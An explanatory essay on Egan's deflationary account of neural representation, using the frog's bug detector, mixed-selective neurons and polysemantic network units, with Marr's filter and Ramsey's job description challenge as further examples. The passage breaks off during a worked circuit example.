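# Content as an explanatory gloss: what deflationary accounts of representation say about neurons and network units that respond to several things

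## Units that respond to several things, and the question of what they represent

Neuroscientists explain perception, memory and decision partly by saying what neurons represent, such as the orientation of an edge, a face or the value of a reward. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks, talk in the same way about the units of a trained model, and some also attribute beliefs or goals to the whole model. Philosophers of mind have long asked what such statements amount to. Egan's *deflationary* answer, in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), is that the internal states are real, but saying what they represent is a commentary that suits the purposes of whoever is explaining the system. Neurons and units that respond to several things are a good test of that answer because it is hard to say which one thing they represent.

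Pressing on a closed eye makes patches of light appear. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, take this to indicate that retinal neurons respond to mechanical pressure as well as to photons. Scientists nevertheless say that these neurons represent light, and never that they represent pressure, because only the response to light is relevant to the visual processing they want to explain. The firing itself doesn't distinguish the two causes, which raises the question of whether a burst of spikes represents light, pressure, either one, or nothing.

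### Vehicle, content and error

The word "representation" covers two things that philosophers distinguish, the vehicle and the content. The *vehicle* is the physical state or pattern of activity that supposedly does the representing, such as a burst of spikes in the retina. The *content* is what the vehicle is about, and it determines when the vehicle is accurate or mistaken. An electrode can record a vehicle, but nobody has said what recording a content would be.

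The mention of mistakes is essential, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows. Someone glances sideways at a piece of crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is some state of the viewer's brain, its target on this occasion is the paper, and its content is cat. The viewer is mistaken because the content doesn't match the target. If the content included everything that ever triggered the state, it would include the paper, and the viewer would have made no mistake.

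Smoke means fire in the sense that, given the right background conditions, where there is smoke there is fire. This kind of meaning cannot be false. If Colleen's spots really are measles spots, for example, she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" can be false, because it means the same thing whether or not she is ill. A theory of content has to get from the first kind of meaning to the second. Neuroscientists also allow for this gap. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, by Pohl, Walker and colleagues, describes people who are poor at telling trees apart and often wrongly represent a tree as a beech, though tree species may still be the feature that their neural response tracks best.

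### The frog and the disjunction problem

The standard example in this literature is a cell in a frog, described in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1968, a reprint of a 1959 paper). Frogs on land hunt by sight, and Lettvin and colleagues felt tempted to call some of the nerve fibres they studied "bug perceivers", though they also called them convexity detectors. They report that such a fibre responds best when a dark object, smaller than the patch of the scene to which the fibre is sensitive, enters that patch, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Changes in the lighting or a moving background of grass and flowers don't affect the response, and the background alone produces none.

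On the crude causal theory of content, a state represents whatever causes states of that type. The firing of the frog's cell then represents flies because flies cause it. If a small dark pellet flicked past the frog also makes the cell fire, the cell seems to misrepresent the pellet as a fly. But pellets are now among the causes of the firing, so by the theory its content is *fly or pellet*, and the firing is accurate. The same happens with every would-be error, because whatever causes it becomes part of the content. This is the *disjunction problem*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and illustrates with a dog and a fox seen in bad light.

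An obvious repair is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, which excludes pellets flicked by experimenters but leaves other candidates for the content. Even under normal conditions, a fly affects the cell only through a pattern of light on the retina, and that pattern also causes the firing. And if flies cause the firing only in good conditions, someone could say that the content is *fly in good conditions*, and a defender of the theory would still need a reason to choose the shorter description, *fly*.

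The frog raises a further difficulty even if only flies ever cross the pond. Flies there are also food and small dark moving things, so the cell's firings fit all three descriptions, which differ only in cases that seldom or never arise. A pellet is neither a fly nor food, but it is a small dark moving thing, so firing at it is correct on the third description. A poisonous fly is a fly but not food. Which of these firings are errors depends on which description gives the content, and that cannot be determined from the history of what caused the cell to fire in the pond. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same puzzle for another prey-detecting neuron, the TSDN, whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People disagree about which, but they are reluctant to accept that there is no answer.

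The question of what something represents also arises for bacteria. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which lead them down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that whether this counts as misrepresentation depends on whether the magnets' job is to indicate oxygen-free water or local magnetic north. If their job is to indicate magnetic north, they worked perfectly.

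In all these cases, at least one trigger is favoured, and the others can be called accidents. There is less reason to draw that distinction when a unit regularly responds to two different things under ordinary conditions. Perhaps the unit then has a disjunctive content. Before asking whether it does, it helps to know how a unit can respond to two things.

### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

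In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) define a neuron as having *mixed selectivity* when its activity depends consistently on two or more statistically independent variables, and *pure selectivity* when it depends on only one. Hubel and Wiesel's early work on the visual cortex led people to expect pure selectivity, but Tye and colleagues regard it as the exception in the cortex, common mainly where sensory signals come in and motor signals go out.

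Mixed selectivity comes in two forms. Take an animal that sees a cue in one of two contexts, and write *S* for the cue and *C* for the context, each equal to 0 or 1. The neuron has *linear* mixed selectivity if its firing rate *r* is a weighted sum of the variables:

*r* = *a* + *bS* + *cC*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. If no choice of constants fits, the selectivity is *nonlinear*. With two variables of two values there is a quick test. Add the rates for "both" and "neither", then subtract the rates for "cue only" and "context only". A linear neuron gives zero. The following invented rates, in spikes per second, show the difference.

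| Unit | Neither | Cue only | Context only | Both | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (cue) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Nonlinear: needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Nonlinear: either will do | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Tye and colleagues sketch a very simple circuit that can produce either form. One input neuron signals the cue, another signals the context, and both send current to a third neuron, which fires once the total passes a threshold. If either current alone can make the third neuron fire a little and both together make it fire most, its selectivity is linear. Its selectivity is nonlinear if neither current is enough alone, so that it fires only when cue and context occur together.

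The difference between linear and nonlinear selectivity affects what later stages of the circuit can do. A *readout* is a later stage that takes a weighted combination of units as its input and, in the simplest version, compares the total with a threshold. If the activity of three neurons is plotted along three axes, each of the four pairings of cue and context is a point. With pure or linear selectivity, the points are the corners of a rectangle, and no single threshold can separate one diagonally opposite pair from the other. If one neuron is replaced with a nonlinear one, the points can form a tetrahedron, which a plane can divide into any two groups. This makes the readout more flexible, but what it learns about the cue in one context carries over less well to another.

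Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on the variables used to describe it. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) define mixed selectivity relative to the parameters the experimenter has chosen. They give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed relative to those two variables, but may not be mixed relative to the value of an action, which combines them. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to praise in an email and to spoken praise, both of which the single word "praise" covers. So a unit sometimes counts as responding to two things because the investigator started with the wrong list of variables. The dimensionality of a population's activity, meaning the number of axes needed to plot the population's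 responses, does not depend on that choice, which is one reason neuroscientists increasingly study populations.

### Conjunctive and polysemantic units

Mixed-selective units include two kinds that differ in how they combine conditions. A *conjunctive* unit responds to one condition and another together, but not to either alone, like the third row of the table. A *polysemantic* unit responds to one thing or another, where the things appear unrelated. Conjunctive units are always nonlinear, but polysemantic units can be linear, since their responses to two unrelated things may add up.

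Standard measures can fail to distinguish the two. Pohl and colleagues quantify how well a neural response *r* represents a feature *s* using entropy, *H*, which measures how much a quantity varies, and mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The response's *sensitivity*, *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*), is roughly how well one can infer the feature from the response. Its *specificity*, *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*), is the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. They note that a response with mixed selectivity is specific only to the combination of its features.

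"Combination" can cover quite different cases here. Suppose two independent features are each present half the time, and one noiseless unit switches on when both are present and another when at least one is. Each unit has a sensitivity of about 0.31 and a specificity of about 0.38 to either feature taken alone, and a specificity of exactly 1 to the pair of features. The "and" unit and the "or" unit therefore score the same, although it seems wrong to give them the same content.

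Research on artificial networks has focused mostly on the polysemantic kind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each drive it strongly and intervening on its activity changes the model's behaviour in connection with both, so correlation with two concepts is not enough. Because such neurons are common, researchers have largely stopped trying to interpret single neurons and look instead for *features*, which are directions or other patterns in a network's activity that people can give a readable label.

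*Superposition* is a hypothesis about why polysemantic units exist. It holds that a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. If so, the features must share units, which makes those units polysemantic. But polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. In a network of two units, feature A might raise both units equally, while feature B raises unit one and lowers unit two. Unit one responds to both features, and so looks polysemantic, because the features' directions don't line up with the individual units. Yet there are only two features for two units, and their directions don't overlap, so adding the two activities recovers A and subtracting them recovers B.

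The same two units can also encode three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at full strength, measuring along either of the other two directions gives minus one half, which is interference. Two readings cannot determine three independent strengths, so no change of axes will fully separate the features. This arrangement, called superposition, still works if the features seldom occur together, because a later stage can ignore the negative readings. It requires a different remedy from the first case.

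Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons do not establish it. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. The distinction also matters for content, because calling a unit polysemantic describes what drives it and what it affects, while naming superposition as the cause already assumes that the network contains distinct features, each with its own direction and identity.

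### Ramsey's job description challenge

Besides asking *which* content a unit has, one may doubt that it has any. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) complains that cognitive scientists often use "representation" to mean little more than an inner state with some causal role. In the *job description challenge*, Ramsey asks them to say, in computational, mechanical or physical terms, what it is for a state to function as a representation inside a system. The fact that the state has content must be relevant in some way to what it does there.

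A biologist who reports finding a pump, but explains that the structure only absorbs a certain chemical, has found a sponge. Similarly, a theory that gives a state only the role of passing a signal along is not a theory about representations, even if the state is called a representation.

Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish meeting the challenge from explaining where content comes from. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, which explains why it carries information about north. But the compass serves as a representation because a traveller consults it to find the way, and someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing about this use. A brain contains no traveller, so the theorist has to describe something that does the consulting without bringing in a second, smaller mind.

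Ramsey thinks that a mere detector, or *receptor*, does not meet the challenge. A receptor, in Ramsey's sense, is a state that some condition in the environment regularly and reliably activates. Ramsey's *The receptor notion and its problems* (2007), a later chapter of the same book, argues that the notion is not a useful posit for cognitive science. Many things respond reliably to something. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, restates the worry with the example of the immune system, which reacts consistently to infections although nobody supposes that its function is to represent them. If reliable response were enough, the claim that minds work by representing would amount only to what Ramsey calls a "remarkably boring thesis", that specific conditions trigger states in them. An account can also be too strict and rule out states that scientists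 usefully treat as representations. Ward notes that several philosophers find Ramsey's dismissal of receptors too quick.

The frog's convexity detector, described only by what activates it, is a receptor in this sense. So is a polysemantic unit if we know only what activates it. A longer list of triggers does not help, because what matters is how the rest of the system uses the unit's activity.

### The main positions

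*Realists* hold that internal states have determinate contents that do not depend on the interests of the people describing them. Ramsey (2021) takes this side in *Defending Representation Realism*. The realist theories most relevant to the frog are those of *teleosemantics*. They hold that a state's content depends on functions, usually on what the state, or the mechanism that produces or uses it, was selected to do.

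*Fictionalists* hold that contents are at best useful fictions. On their view, saying that the cell represents flies may help people predict what it does and organise their observations of it, but nothing in the frog makes the statement literally true.

*Eliminativists* would do without the notion of representation in some or all of cognitive science. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa report that some critics want to remove the term "neural representation" from scientific use. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* discusses the radically enactive view, which denies that cognition always rests on states with content.

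Deflationists accept representational vehicles but reinterpret their contents. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's version as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, by Mace and Roskies, describes it as combining realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. On this view, researchers can discover the frog's cell and its effects, but the choice among "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" as its content depends on the purpose of the explanation. Egan draws this conclusion partly from the indeterminacy of content in the frog case.

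## How Egan's account separates explanation from gloss

Computational theories in psychology and neuroscience explain capacities such as seeing and reaching by describing what the nervous system computes. Egan divides such a theory into the *theory proper*, which explains the capacity, and the *intentional gloss*. The gloss is an informal description of internal states as being about things in the world, which theorists add for some purpose. For the frog, the cell's causes and effects belong to the theory proper, and the statement that its firing represents a fly belongs to the gloss. Egan set out this division in papers from 2014 to 2020 and again in the 2025 book.

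### An adding machine

Egan's simplest example, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), is a device that adds, which she describes with two mappings. The *realization function* groups the device's physical states into types, ignoring differences that don't affect how it works. The *interpretation function* maps these types to numbers.

Imagine a device with two input wires and one output wire. It responds in the same way to any voltage between 1.5 and 2.5 on the first wire, so the realization function puts all those voltages into one type, *s*₁, and the interpretation function maps *s*₁ to 2. Voltages between 2.5 and 3.5 on the second wire form another type, *s*₂, which maps to 3. Together these inputs cause the output wire to enter a state *s*₃, which maps to 5. The device computes addition if the same pattern holds for every pair of inputs in its range, that is, if

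*f*(*s*₃) = *f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂)

whenever *s*₁ and *s*₂ cause *s*₃, where *f* is the interpretation function. The states cause one another. The numbers don't cause anything.

The types of state are the vehicles. Egan takes them to be as real as genes, which molecular biologists also group by what they do, while ignoring some of their chemistry. The numbers are the device's *mathematical content*, which does not specify whether the device is adding apples or votes.

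Real devices add only approximately. The philosopher Mohan Matthen objected that neural networks are too jittery for anyone to say without qualification that they compute a precise function. In *Explaining Representation*, Egan replies that hand calculators are noisy too, and that any physical system computes a function only when idealized. If no neural structure could compute the proposed function even when idealized, the model would be wrong.

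### Marr's filter

A more realistic example comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose 1982 theory includes a filter that works on the retinal image at an early stage. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), uses it to show which description of a mechanism matters to a computational theorist. The filter takes in the light intensity *L* at each point of the image and computes

∇²(*G* ∗ *L*)

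Here *G* ∗ *L* is a blurred image, in which each point is an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function *G*. The Laplacian, ∇², measures how fast the slope of the brightness changes at each point. A place where the result changes sign is a *zero-crossing*, and it marks a sharp change in brightness.

A row of six points with intensities 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 illustrates the idea, leaving out the blurring. For each inner point, adding the intensities of its two neighbours and subtracting twice its own intensity gives 0, 10, −10, 0. The sign changes between the third and fourth points, where dark meets light.

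This description doesn't mention edges or vision. Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an auditory system. She makes a similar point about Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's position. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the required movement is (3, 4). A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction. Describing a mechanism this way lets theorists use what they already know about the function and how devices can compute it.

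### Explaining success without content

The mathematical function alone doesn't explain how anyone sees, so the theory proper has other parts too.

| Part of the theory proper | In the case of Marr's filter |
|---|---|
| Function computed | The Laplacian of the blurred image |
| Algorithm, structures and processes | The steps that compute it, and what later stages do with the zero-crossings |
| Realization | The nerve cells that carry out those steps |
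| Ecological component | In the normal environment, sharp changes that coincide at several scales of blurring usually come from the boundaries of objects or from changes in reflectance or lighting |

The *ecological component* consists of general facts about the organism's normal surroundings, especially reliable correlations between its internal states and things outside it. It belongs in the theory because whether the filter would help an animal see depends on the environment.

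Suppose an animal steers round a rock. The light from the rock differs from the light from the ground, so the filter's output crosses zero along the rock's outline. Later stages respond where zero-crossings coincide at several scales, and they turn the animal away from those places. In this environment objects often end there, so the animal avoids the rock. In poor light a shadow may produce the same zero-crossings, and the same steps then explain why the animal makes a pointless detour. This explanation relies on causes, a computation and a regularity in the environment, and doesn't require the claim that anything represents an edge. Egan concludes in *Content is pragmatic* (2020) that "represents edge" is shorthand for facts about such correlations.

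Choosing which correlations to include in an explanation might bring content back into it. A reader of Egan's Brains Blog precis of her book *Deflating Mental Representation* made a similar objection. The reader argued that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, and that a theorist's goals determine which correlations seem relevant, so the line between theory and gloss can't hold. Egan accepted that theorists start from a capacity they describe in terms of meaning, and that relevance depends partly on purpose, but she denied that the explanation itself must then be about meaning.

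Egan's position is stronger here than the objection suggests. A theory can list the cell's correlations with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and all three hold whatever anyone wants to know. The three corresponding contents are incompatible, because whether firing at a pellet is a mistake depends on which of them the cell has. A theorist's purposes may therefore decide which correlations the theory mentions but not whether they hold, whereas on Egan's view those purposes help to decide what the content is. Whether the theory proper explains everything that needs explaining is a separate dispute, in which *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends an explanatory role for content.

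### What the gloss is for

People want to know how they can see what is in front of them, and an answer in terms of Laplacians and zero-crossings doesn't obviously address that question. Theorists show how the mathematics bears on it when they describe a structure as representing an edge. Egan calls such content "connective tissue" between the mechanism and the everyday capacity, and regards making this link as the gloss's main purpose.

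The linguist Noam Chomsky also separates Marr's theory from its informal presentation, but he considers the presentation much less useful. For Chomsky, calling a structure a representation of a cube only identifies a type of structure by its role in processing, and there need not be anything that the structure is about. Egan says this is like keeping the adding machine's physical states and removing the numbers. She objects that computational theories do interpret states as standing for mathematical objects. She also objects that Chomsky still wants to explain competences, such as understanding speech. Calling something a competence implies that it can go well or badly, and theorists need the gloss to connect their mechanisms to competences in that sense.

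A gloss also picks out one part of a causal chain. Light from a fly reaches the frog's retina, the cell fires, the tongue shoots out and food reaches the stomach. A biologist explaining how the frog fits into its environment will probably choose *fly* as the content, while one explaining how its visual mechanism works may prefer *small dark moving thing*. *Frog food* draws attention to what happens after the cell fires. Sometimes the outside causes are too varied to be useful. The structure that Marr labels EDGE can respond to a change in depth, surface angle, lighting or reflectance, so a theorist may prefer to speak of discontinuities in the image, just to keep track of what the system is doing at that stage.

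Early in an investigation, attributing content can stand in for describing a mechanism that is not yet known. A vision scientist may guess that some cells represent edges, then look for those cells and find out exactly what drives them. Neuroscientists discovered that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, which led them to other cells that respond to head direction or to boundaries. The philosopher William Bechtel argues, against Egan, that the goal of such research is to determine what the cells represent. Egan replies that the achievement is finding out what makes the cells fire and how they affect behaviour, and that talk of representation then adds nothing of theoretical significance. The history of the research fits both descriptions, because the experiments that establish the causes and effects of the cells' firing are the same ones that would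 establish what the cells represent.

Attributing content also lets us sort the system's runs into accurate and mistaken ones. When a shadow triggers the structure that normally responds to edges, the filter has calculated correctly. The run counts as a mistake only because the gloss gives the structure the content *edge*, and only relative to the task of seeing what is where. If a damaged filter calculated incorrectly, the error would instead be relative to its mathematical content.

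### Two arguments for the division

Egan has two arguments against treating ordinary contents such as *fly* or *edge* as part of the theory proper. One concerns how theories classify states:

1. A computational theory classifies internal states by the function they help to compute, the algorithm and the physical realization.
2. Two mechanisms can be alike in all these respects although a sensible theorist would give their states different contents, or give one of them no content.
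3. So a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none, which means that its content is not essential to it.

Egan supports the second premise with a thought experiment about a mechanism called Visua, which computes depth from disparities in the retinal image. On Earth, its states correlate with the edges of objects. On a planet where light behaves differently, the same states in an exact physical duplicate, Twin Visua, correlate with shadows. Tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see. The two mechanisms compute the same functions by the same algorithms in the same hardware, but it makes sense to say that one represents edges and the other represents shadows.

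An editor then wants one textbook to sell on both planets. Its author invents the content *edgedow*, which covers edges and shadows and is as scientifically respectable as *edge*. But readers on Earth dislike the book because they need an appendix to relate edgedows to their questions about edges. The editor gives up and commissions a separate gloss for each planet, to accompany one shared computational theory. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan gives a more general version of this point. One reason to separate theory from gloss is that scientists want their theories to hold universally, including in surroundings where a particular gloss wouldn't apply.

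The other argument concerns what could make one content the right one:

1. If a state's content were a natural fact about it, some relation between the state and the world would single out that content, and we could describe the relation without mentioning meaning or anyone's purposes.
2. The relations that philosophers have proposed leave several candidates in play.
3. When scientists settle on one candidate, their explanatory purposes help to decide which.
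4. So no privileged natural relation fixes content, which depends partly on the purposes of whoever is explaining the system.

Egan supports the second premise by surveying theories of content. Causal theories and theories based on biological function both have trouble determining which of the candidates the frog's cell represents. Theories based on resemblance, such as a map's resemblance to a landscape, have trouble because an internal structure resembles many things. Egan adds a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A detector of undetached fly parts would feed the frog just as well as a detector of flies, and theorists say "fly" because that is how people ordinarily talk.

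The failure of past theories doesn't prove that every future theory will fail, and Egan grants that a realist may keep looking. She adds that if a relation were complicated enough to pick out one content, we might wonder why *that* relation should determine content at all.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes a way to choose between the frog's correlations. The correlation between the cell's firing and little black things helps to explain why evolution preserved the mechanism, but only if we add that little black things around the frog tend to be nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it directly, without that added fact, so Shea takes *nutritious flying object* to be the content. Egan answers that all these correlations are objective and that the frog exploits them equally, so favouring the one that gives the most transparent explanation brings in theorists'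 preferences. Shea replies that causal explanation is used throughout the sciences, so content is no more relative to our interests than the properties in any other science. The second premise fails for the frog if the difference between direct and indirect explanations exists in the frog's history, and not just in how people like to explain it.

### Realist replies

Orlandi thinks that the argument from classification begs the question. Part of the auditory system may compute the same function as Marr's filter, but a realist will dispute whether its states are then of the *same kind* as the visual ones. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where, and these are different instruments if we classify by use.

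The barometer example shows that classifying things by use is possible and often sensible, but not that computational theories do so. An explanation of how the barometer's needle moves will be much the same for both instruments. Egan says we should settle such questions by looking at actual models and asking what they imply about changed circumstances. Her examples are good evidence about Marr's filter and the theory of reaching, which are highly mathematical, but they don't establish the point for every theory in neuroscience.

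Orlandi's other reply is more convincing. Someone who is a parent might never have had children, but is still a parent. In the same way, the toad's state can have a genuine meaning in the toad even if it might have meant something else in another system. So the argument from classification shows at most that computational theories don't need content to classify states. The case that content isn't a natural fact therefore depends on the argument from indeterminacy.

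Orlandi and Ramsey find that second argument unpersuasive. Orlandi observes that our inability to say exactly what the toad's neurons represent doesn't imply that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Some attributions are plainly worse than others, given how the mechanism works and the environment it works in. Egan agrees with this last point. On her view, nobody could justifiably say that a state represents share prices unless it tracked the market.

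A realist could therefore accept that contents are real but unspecific. If the frog's cell fires at a healthy fly, the firing is correct on all three candidate contents. If an electrode makes it fire with nothing in view, the firing is wrong on all three. If it fires at a pellet, the firing is correct on one and wrong on the others. The realist can say that the first two verdicts are facts about the frog and that no fact settles whether firing at a pellet is correct. This position gives up the requirement, which Egan regards as widely accepted, that a theory of content should deliver determinate contents, but it still allows for error without appealing to anyone's purposes.

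Egan would instead describe the electrode case as a firing without any of its normal causes. In her reply to Mace and Roskies, she calls the features that neural activity correlates with "objective determinants of content, not content itself". The disagreement is about whether firing without the normal causes is already a mistake or becomes one only when somebody interprets the cell. Realists who appeal to function say it is already a mistake, because the cell has failed to perform its function.

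### Whether mathematical content is content at all

Orlandi also doubts that mathematical content is really content. Egan claims only that a mathematical description maps onto the states of a physical system. The mapping captures the system's causal organization and predicts its behaviour, but Orlandi sees little explanatory value in adding that the system represents numbers. Egan partly agrees. Her 2014 paper treats mathematical content as essential to computational states, but in the summary of her book she sees little point in asking whether a structure *really* represents a particular vector. The book compares the mapping to measurement: an object can weigh seven grams without having any meaningful relation to the number seven.

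If content determines when a state is mistaken, mathematical content seems to qualify only once we have chosen which function a device is supposed to compute. An adding machine that gives 6 for 2 and 3 has gone wrong. But if it always gives one too many, it computes the function *n* + *m* + 1 perfectly, and we call it a bad adder only because its makers wanted it to add. The choice between these two functions resembles the choice between *fly* and *food*. Facchin (2022), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical contents fail the usual tests for a theory of content, including determinacy and naturalism.

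In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir raises the problem using a working device. Its output voltage is high if at least one of its inputs is high. Whether it computes "or" or "and" depends on which voltage we map to 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
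| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is "or" and the fourth is "and". Shagrir connects the device to a robot arm in two ways. In one arrangement a touch on either side moves the arm, and in the other only a touch on both sides does. The "or" description explains the first and the "and" description explains the second, although the device is the same. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent, such as a touch on the left, determines which function the device computes. Ordinary content would then help determine the mathematical content, and part of the gloss would belong to the theory proper.

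Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that the difference between the two arrangements is causal. Once we know how the device responds to each voltage, no fact about meaning is left to settle. This seems right about the arm, whose movements anyone could predict from the wiring. But if the wiring outside the device determines whether it computes "or" or "and", then its function depends on its surroundings, whereas Egan says Marr's filter computes the same function in any surroundings. She could reply that only the table of voltages belongs to the device and that "or" and "and" are two ways of describing it, but then mathematical content would be a convenient description too.

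That outcome wouldn't damage the explanation of how the animal misses the rock, which relies on causes and correlations, but it would weaken Egan's case against Chomsky, since one of her objections was that computational theories do assign mathematical contents. Egan cites the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo's defence of pragmatism about content alongside her own, yet Shagrir lists him among those who leave the interpretation function out of computational theory. So a pragmatist about ordinary content doesn't have to agree with Egan about mathematical content.

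### Whether deflation leaves a reason to posit representations

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend the radically enactive view, argue that correlation and biological function can't by themselves produce content. They see three options: give up content, hope for some other natural basis for it, or accept it as a basic feature of the world. They choose the first, at least for some forms of cognition. Egan offers a fourth option, keeping content but confining it to the gloss.

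*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues against this kind of compromise. Theorists posited mental representations because they expected content to help explain cognition. If talk of representation is only a convenient label, that motive disappears, and the deflationist's arguments become reasons to think that some cognition has no content.

Egan's 2020 paper answers Ramsey's related worry that an account may explain representation away. Biochemistry explains life through carbon-based molecules, without the vital force people once believed in. Egan likewise expects a successful explanation of our ability to represent to do without the notion of representation. She also rejects Ramsey's demand that a state's content explain what the state does. In her view, a state has its causal role first, and theorists then choose a content that captures part of that role. Their interpretation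 makes the state a representation and not merely a link in a causal chain.

Egan's gloss doesn't meet Ramsey's job description challenge, because it is a scientist's interpretation of a state and not a role the state plays inside the system. The traveller in Ramsey's example consults the compass, whereas the scientist only observes the system. Egan does require theorists to show how the system uses a structure before they assign it a content, but she counts that use among the causal facts.

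Hutto and Myin are right that Egan gives up one traditional reason for positing representations. She still has reason to posit vehicles, because they do causal work, and to attribute contents, because they help in explaining. Egan concedes in her book that eliminativists are right in a sense, and Chirimuuta quotes the passage in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* as a sign of sympathy with them. Egan denies in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta* that anyone has to choose between the scientific picture and the everyday one. Still, a neuroscientist who accepts Egan's account and reports that a cell represents flies is claiming less about the cell than a realist who reports the same thing.

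Fictionalists also think that such reports claim less than they seem to, but Egan rejects their view because fictional objects can't cause anything and vehicles do. The philosopher Mark Sprevak has discussed a fictionalist reading of neural representation without endorsing it. Rosa Cao differs from Egan about vehicles. Mace and Roskies class Cao as a pragmatist about both vehicles and contents, and they suspect that Egan's account will collapse into either that position or realism. Egan replies that she has separate reasons for being a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about contents.

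## The account applied to single mixed-selective units

Neuroscientists seldom know a circuit completely, so a disagreement about what a neuron represents may be about a missing detail of the mechanism. We can write down every connection in a small invented circuit. If people who know all of them still disagree about what a unit represents, their disagreement isn't about the mechanism. The three circuits below contain linear, conjunctive and polysemantic units.

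### One unit for a sum and one for a difference

Imagine an animal that turns its head when it hears a tone and blinks when it sees a flash. Let *X* be 1 when the tone sounds and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* do the same for the flash. Two units each receive both signals:

*n*₁ = *X*/2 + *Y*/2

*n*₂ = *X*/2 − *Y*/2

A negative value means activity below the resting rate. One readout adds the two units' values and drives the head turn. Another subtracts *n*₂ from *n*₁ and drives the blink.

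| Present | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₁ + *n*₂ (head turn) | *n*₁ − *n*₂ (blink) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Flash | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In Egan's terms, the theory proper contains the function computed, which turns *X* and *Y* into half their sum and half their difference, and then back into *X* and *Y*. It also contains the structures, which are two units with weights of plus or minus one half and two readouts with weights of plus or minus one. Its ecological component is the fact that tones switch on *X* and flashes switch on *Y* in this animal's environment.

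This is enough to explain why the animal turns its head at a tone without blinking. The tone puts both units at 0.5, so their sum is 1 and their difference is 0. We can also work out what damage would do. If *n*₂ is stuck at 0, a tone alone or a flash alone gives 0.5 on each readout, so the animal half turns its head and half blinks.

The explanation doesn't depend on what *n*₁ represents when its activity is 0.5. Someone could say that it represents the tone, the flash, the presence of at least one of them, or half the number of stimuli. Someone could also say that it represents nothing and that only the pair of activities has content. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) come close to this last option in *Why neurons mix*. They write that the activity of a single mixed-selective neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself" and that only the other neurons make it possible to disambiguate the information.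 They are discussing nonlinear neurons, but the remark also fits *n*₁, because the value of *n*₂ shows whether 0.5 came from the tone or the flash.

A realist could say that Fusi and colleagues located the content in the population, while a deflationist would read their remark as good advice about what to gloss. "Tone" is a helpful label for the sum, which goes up and down with the tone and drives the head turn. A researcher whose electrode reaches only *n*₁ would find "number of stimuli" a more helpful label for its activity.

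### A unit that responds to a combination

Suppose the animal gets food for pressing a lever when the tone or the flash comes alone, but not when they come together. Each of two input units, *x* and *y*, is 1 when its stimulus is present and 0 when it isn't.

No readout that compares a weighted sum of *x* and *y* with a threshold can solve this task. The threshold must be at least 0, or the animal would press when neither stimulus is present. Each weight must exceed the threshold, so that either stimulus alone produces a press. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, so the animal wrongly presses when both stimuli are present.

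One conjunctive unit solves the problem:

*c* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

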